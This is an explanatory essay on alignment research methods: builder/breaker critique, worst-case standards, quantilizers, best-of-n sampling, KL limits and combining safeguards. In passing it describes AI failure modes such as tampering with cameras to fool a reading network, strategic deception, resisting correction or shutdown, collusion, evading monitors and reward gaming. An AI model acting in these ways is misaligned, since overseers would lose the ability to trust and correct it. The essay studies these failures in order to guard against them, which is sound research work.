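Most of this extra harm comes from relying on a method, not from studying it. An experiment with MONA in a small grid endangers nobody, but a company that released a powerful agent because MONA had worked in the grid would be taking a serious risk. False confidence is therefore a good reason to be strict about which methods developers rely on, but a much weaker reason to discourage research on them. Studying a method and relying on it are hard to keep separate, however, when the companies that pay for much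 of the research also want to release the product.

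## How to judge a proposal when rejections can be overturned

A useful way to judge research ideas is to treat each failure as a reason to change the proposal, and only sometimes as a reason to drop it.

### Builder and breaker

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm that might produce an aligned AI and trying to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds such a story, he changes the algorithm or looks for a new one. He wants a competitive algorithm for which he can't tell any such story.

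The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later presented this method as a dialogue between a Builder, who makes proposals, and a Breaker, who tries to break them. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* compares it to the ordinary method of philosophy and recommends playing it as a cooperative game, because safety researchers on both sides share a goal.

Suppose an AI guards a warehouse of medicines, and its owners want to know whether the medicines are still there. The builder proposes using cases where people know the answer to train a second network to read the AI's internal activity and answer questions. The breaker replies that this network might learn to say whatever a person watching the cameras would believe. It would then be right in every training case but wrong once the AI tampered with the cameras. The builder adds training cases with faulty cameras. The breaker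 replies that the same failure could occur with any tampering that people can't detect, so the builder needs something other than more examples.

Christiano counts the breaker's story about how an idea could fail as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. But he doesn't drop an idea as soon as he has such a story. He could always tell one about iterated amplification, yet until mid-2017 he thought something like it might work without many big changes. He also sees no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one.

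### Worst-case and average-case standards

Christiano uses a worst-case standard. Suppose researchers have four theories of how neural networks learn, with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, and a proposal is safe under all but the last. An average-case standard might accept the proposal because it has a 95% chance of success. A worst-case standard rejects it because it fails under one plausible theory. Any proposal that is safe under all four passes both standards, so the worst-case standard always rejects at least as many proposals.

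Christiano prefers it because most methods depend on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet, and he thinks it should be possible to avoid the worst misalignment whatever those facts turn out to be. He compares such misalignment to insecure software, which is common but results from avoidable mistakes. He admits he wouldn't expect an engineer to design a bridge that stays up in the worst case, so his standard rests partly on an intuition that alignment is different.

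A worst-case standard is most appropriate when the case can be chosen by an adversary, such as an AI that knows which kinds of misbehaviour its monitor misses. It also makes sense when even a single failure would be irreversible. A useful writing assistant would fail the standard for no good reason if its mistakes were visible and easy to correct. The standard also does little to help a company choose between two imperfect safeguards, because both fail it.

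More recent work at ARC tries to connect the two standards. One of ARC's researchers notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than what it does. If a network's weights could hide a dangerous algorithm this way, inspecting the finished network would fail in the worst case. ARC therefore hopes to watch the network throughout training and record each new structure as it forms. With that record, an unusual network might look like a typical member of a narrower group, and a method that works on average for that group might then work for it. ARC can estimate the average output of simple random networks more efficiently than by testing samples, but it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of using recorded structure in this way.

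### What to write down when rejecting an idea

A rejection is easier to reopen if the critic records the premise it depends on and the level of AI capability at which it applies. The critic should also state whether the idea is useless or only insufficient on its own, and what observation would overturn the rejection.

Soares's objection to ARC's plan for reading an AI's knowledge would make a good entry. It assumes that once the AI makes the sharp left turn, it will form concepts the reading network can't follow. The objection applies to systems that have made this turn, and leaves open whether the plan would work on weaker ones. A reading network that kept working while an AI rapidly acquired new concepts would count against the objection. Soares would still ask how to keep the reading network honest, since by then it would be a very capable AI itself.

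Recording premises also shows when several rejections depend on the same one. Soares also used the sharp left turn to argue against truthful AI and against Hubinger's hope of finding a training method that produces systems that are both capable and aligned. If somebody showed that the turn won't happen, all three rejections would need to be reconsidered.

Whether people judge a proposal useless or only insufficient affects what they do next. Soares doubts that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, will solve the hardest part of alignment, but he strongly supports more work on it because better tools would make other plans more effective. Someone who recorded only his doubts might cut funding for research he wants to expand.

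A critic who can't name any observation that would change the verdict may still be right, but other people won't know when to reconsider it.

### Taylor's quantilizer

A 2015 proposal shows how much these details matter. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, wanted an AI that would pursue a goal without going to extremes. An AI told to make money on the stock market, for example, might cause a crash because nobody made avoiding crashes part of its goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains her alternative, the quantilizer, which starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

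Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops everything outside the top fraction, which has a total probability of q, and divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If h(a) is the harm an action does, and harm is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

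Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a).

A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the trusted level, however badly people specified the goal. If one in a million of the trading plans that trusted people would choose causes a $10 billion crash, the expected harm of their plans is $10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 times, so its expected harm is at most $1 million. An AI that maximised profit would cause the crash every time if that plan made the most money.

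Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better if all anyone knows about the hidden harm is its average under the trusted distribution. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases that don't fit that description. The guarantee requires a limit on how much good an action can do beyond what the stated goal measures. Suppose half the trusted actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, so the average is zero. If the harmful half scores better on the stated goal, a 0.5-quantilizer always picks from that half and does 100 units of harm.

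Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* defends the assumption that trusted people do little hidden harm on average. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make. This argument is more convincing for familiar tasks than for new ones, where people may not know which of their habits are dangerous.

Carey also tested the idea on three simple computer tasks with flawed goals. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an AI that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximiser on all three tasks. Compared with simple imitation of the human examples, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied.

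### One choice and a hundred choices

Taylor showed that quantilizers can behave badly in repeated games. For example, suppose a company's trusted managers decide each morning whether to borrow a little more money, and do so half the time. Borrowing always raises that day's profit, which is the goal, but borrowing every day for the whole period bankrupts the company. A 0.5-quantilizer that chooses separately each morning would borrow every time and bankrupt the company.

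| Length of the period | Trusted managers go bankrupt | Quantilizer choosing each day separately | Quantilizer choosing one plan for the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 days | 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% |
| 100 days | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 100% | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ |

The bound holds for a single day, since 100% is twice 50%. Over 100 days, each choice still stays within the bound, but the risk of bankruptcy is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times the trusted level. The guarantee fails because the harm comes from a combination of individually normal choices. If each day's borrowing did separate harm, the total would be at most twice the trusted total.

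Applying the quantilizer once to complete 100-day plans restores the bound. But this requires knowing how likely trusted people are to follow each complete plan, and the AI must commit in advance to a plan, or at least to a rule for responding to events.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method with a similar guarantee. The AI draws n actions from the trusted distribution and takes the one with the highest score. If one action drawn from that distribution has expected harm H, n of them have a combined expected harm of nH. The chosen action is one of the n, so its expected harm can't exceed nH.

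Best-of-10 sampling therefore has the same limit as a 0.1-quantilizer, ten times the trusted level. Within that limit, the quantilizer picks higher-scoring actions on average, at the 95th percentile of trusted actions compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. Best-of-10 also has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of drawing nothing from the top tenth. The advantage of best-of-n is that it needs only a source of samples and a way to score them. Developers can use it with a language model by generating ten answers and keeping the highest-scoring one.

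Picking the better of two sampled decisions has the same weakness when repeated. If the company did this each morning, it would borrow on 75% of mornings, and its risk of going bankrupt over 100 days would be about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the trusted level.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a discussion in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem. Sampling needs no special training but takes a lot of computation when q is small, since a limit of 1,000 times the trusted level means generating 1,000 options for every choice.

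One forum commenter went further and called quantilization a dead end, arguing that an AI with a modest goal might still fight people who threatened to stop it. This is a good objection to an AI that merely settles for less, but a quantilizer would rarely start such a fight if trusted people almost never would. The commenter would need to explain why the trusted distribution doesn't rule this out.

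### Cohen's objection to imitated trust

Developers don't have an exact list of what trusted people would do and how often, so they would train an AI to imitate those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a system close to that AI doesn't keep it close to the people.

Suppose trusted engineers would never switch off an alarm while it was sounding. The imitator was trained on few examples of alarms, so it gives switching one off a probability of 0.1%. If that action scores best, a 0.01-quantilizer based on the imitator takes it 10% of the time. This is only 100 times the imitator's rate, but the engineers would never do it.

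Cohen and colleagues studied a related limit that developers commonly use when training language models. It restricts the KL divergence between the trained system and its base model, an imitator trained only to predict text:

KL = Σ π(a) × log[π(a)/β(a)]

Here π(a) is the trained system's probability for an action and β(a) is the base model's. A q-quantilizer has a divergence of log(1/q) from its base distribution, which is about 4.6 in natural logarithms when q is 0.01.

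They argue that a careful imitator can't rule out unfamiliar behaviour in a new situation, especially simple behaviour, and that training for reward will push the system towards whatever hasn't been ruled out. They proved, for an idealised predictor, that a system can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to a strategy that earns almost the highest possible reward. This can require only a small divergence from the imitator, depending on how short a computer program could describe the event and the reward, among other things. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

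In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited its total divergence from the base model over a conversation to 10 or 20. The model learned to say nothing for much of the conversation, because the student then tended to say nothing either, and an empty reply earned a safe, neutral score. An AI judge preferred the base model's conversations 85% of the time with a limit of 10 and 89% with a limit of 20.

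A limit of 10 allows the system to consistently behave in a way that the base model would in only about one in 22,000 conversations (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubted that even this share of real conversations had a teacher this silent, so the system had probably moved further from people than from the base model that imitates them. When they made conversations longer without raising the total limit, silence was at least as common, even though the average divergence per word fell. They therefore recommended limiting the total divergence, which fits the example of the 100 borrowing decisions.

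The experiment is modest evidence for the theory. A silent teacher is unhelpful but not dangerous. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested whether the best strategies are usually simple. The experiment also used a limit on divergence rather than a quantilizer.

One proposal uses a more cautious imitator, which considers several plausible theories of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one theory is that engineers never switch off the alarm, the imitator gives switching it off a probability of zero. When the theories disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the AI asks a person for help. As long as the correct theory is among those considered, staying close to this imitator keeps the AI at least as close to the trusted people. But nobody knows how to build a practical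 version, and the AI would sometimes stop and wait for help.

The quantilizer's record might then read as follows.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which claim do the objections defeat? | That a quantilizer is safe for long tasks when it works from an imitation of people |
| Which premises do they need? | Harm can come from combinations of choices, and the imitation allows actions that people would never take |
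| At what capability do they apply? | When the AI can find high-scoring actions or strategies that the imitation has not ruled out |
| Useless or insufficient? | Insufficient, since the bound holds for single choices from a known distribution |
| What would reopen it? | A practical imitator that asks for help, together with a way to choose whole plans |

### When insufficient measures add up

A safeguard that is insufficient alone may still be valuable in combination with others. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, all three miss only 0.1% of dangerous actions (0.1³). If they always fail together, they still miss 10%, and the second and third safeguards add no protection.

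A small shared weakness loses most of the benefit of combining safeguards. If 1% of dangerous actions defeat all three safeguards for the same reason, and the rest of their failures are independent, all three miss about 1.1% of dangerous actions, 11 times as many as if all their failures were independent. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would lower the figure only to about 1.0%.

A proposal's value depends on what is already in place. Suppose a company has a safeguard that misses 10% of harmful actions. Adding a second that misses 5%, all of which the first also misses, would leave 5% undetected. Adding one that misses 20%, but independently of the first, would leave only 2%. Critics who compared the two candidates separately would reject the one that helps more.

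Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to look for shared weaknesses. The table gives their verdicts on four: training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, debate, and representation engineering. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

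| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not pay much for safety | Holds | Holds | Unclear | Holds |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in jumps | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Deceptive alignment appears early | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | Holds |
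| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

Adding AI feedback to human feedback fills none of the gaps, because both rely on much the same training process. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since only the last condition could make both fail. Dung and Mai recommend research into combining them, though nobody has shown that debate works in the usual training process for leading models. Representation engineering also wouldn't reduce the resources debate needs, so that doubt remains.

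The table's entries are tentative judgements, not measured failure rates. Two techniques that "may fail" under the same condition might fail on different occasions, and two with different entries might share a weakness that the table doesn't list. The table is more useful for deciding which combinations to test than for estimating how safe they would be.

### Whether finding a flaw is more reliable than confirming a solution

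The builder and breaker method depends on people being better at finding flaws than at confirming that a solution works. The main argument for this is that one counterexample refutes a general claim. Anyone can check the borrowing example in a few minutes, but no number of good single decisions would show that a quantilizer is safe over 100 days.

Testing confirms safety slowly by comparison. Even 3,000 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,000 (at the usual 95% confidence level), and that limit holds only if later cases resemble the trials. ARC's researchers try never to assume that a model's unseen behaviour resembles the behaviour they have seen, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers.

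A proof can cover cases that nobody has tested, but only if its assumptions hold. Christiano expected that, for almost any practical system supposedly proven secure, he could quickly describe possible attacks that the proof didn't rule out.

Many alleged flaws are only stories about systems that don't exist. A critic can be as wrong about an unbuilt AI as its designer, so counting every story as plausible until somebody disproves it makes it easy to reject a proposal by mistake. Real flaws can also be extremely hard to find, as the obfuscated arguments in debate showed. When Christiano can no longer think of a way for an algorithm to fail, the reason may be that his imagination is limited rather than that the algorithm is safe. Dung and Mai think four of their seven techniques would be threatened if checking is not much easier than doing, and that would threaten human reviewers too.

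The answer also depends on what share of proposals are sound, as it does with Ngo's doubts about proposals that pass review. Suppose critics reject 90% of unsound proposals and 30% of sound ones.

| Share of proposals that are sound | Rejections that are correct | Acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 64% |
| 50% | 75% | 88% |

A rejection is more reliable than an acceptance when sound proposals are rare, but less reliable when half of all proposals are sound. People who think alignment is very hard therefore have a consistent reason to trust critics more, but they can't use the critics' rejections as independent evidence that sound proposals are rare.

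Even without settling that question, critics can make their rejections more reliable by giving counterexamples that other people can check. If this cut the share of sound proposals they rejected from 30% to 2%, about 98% of their rejections would be correct, even if half of all proposals were sound.
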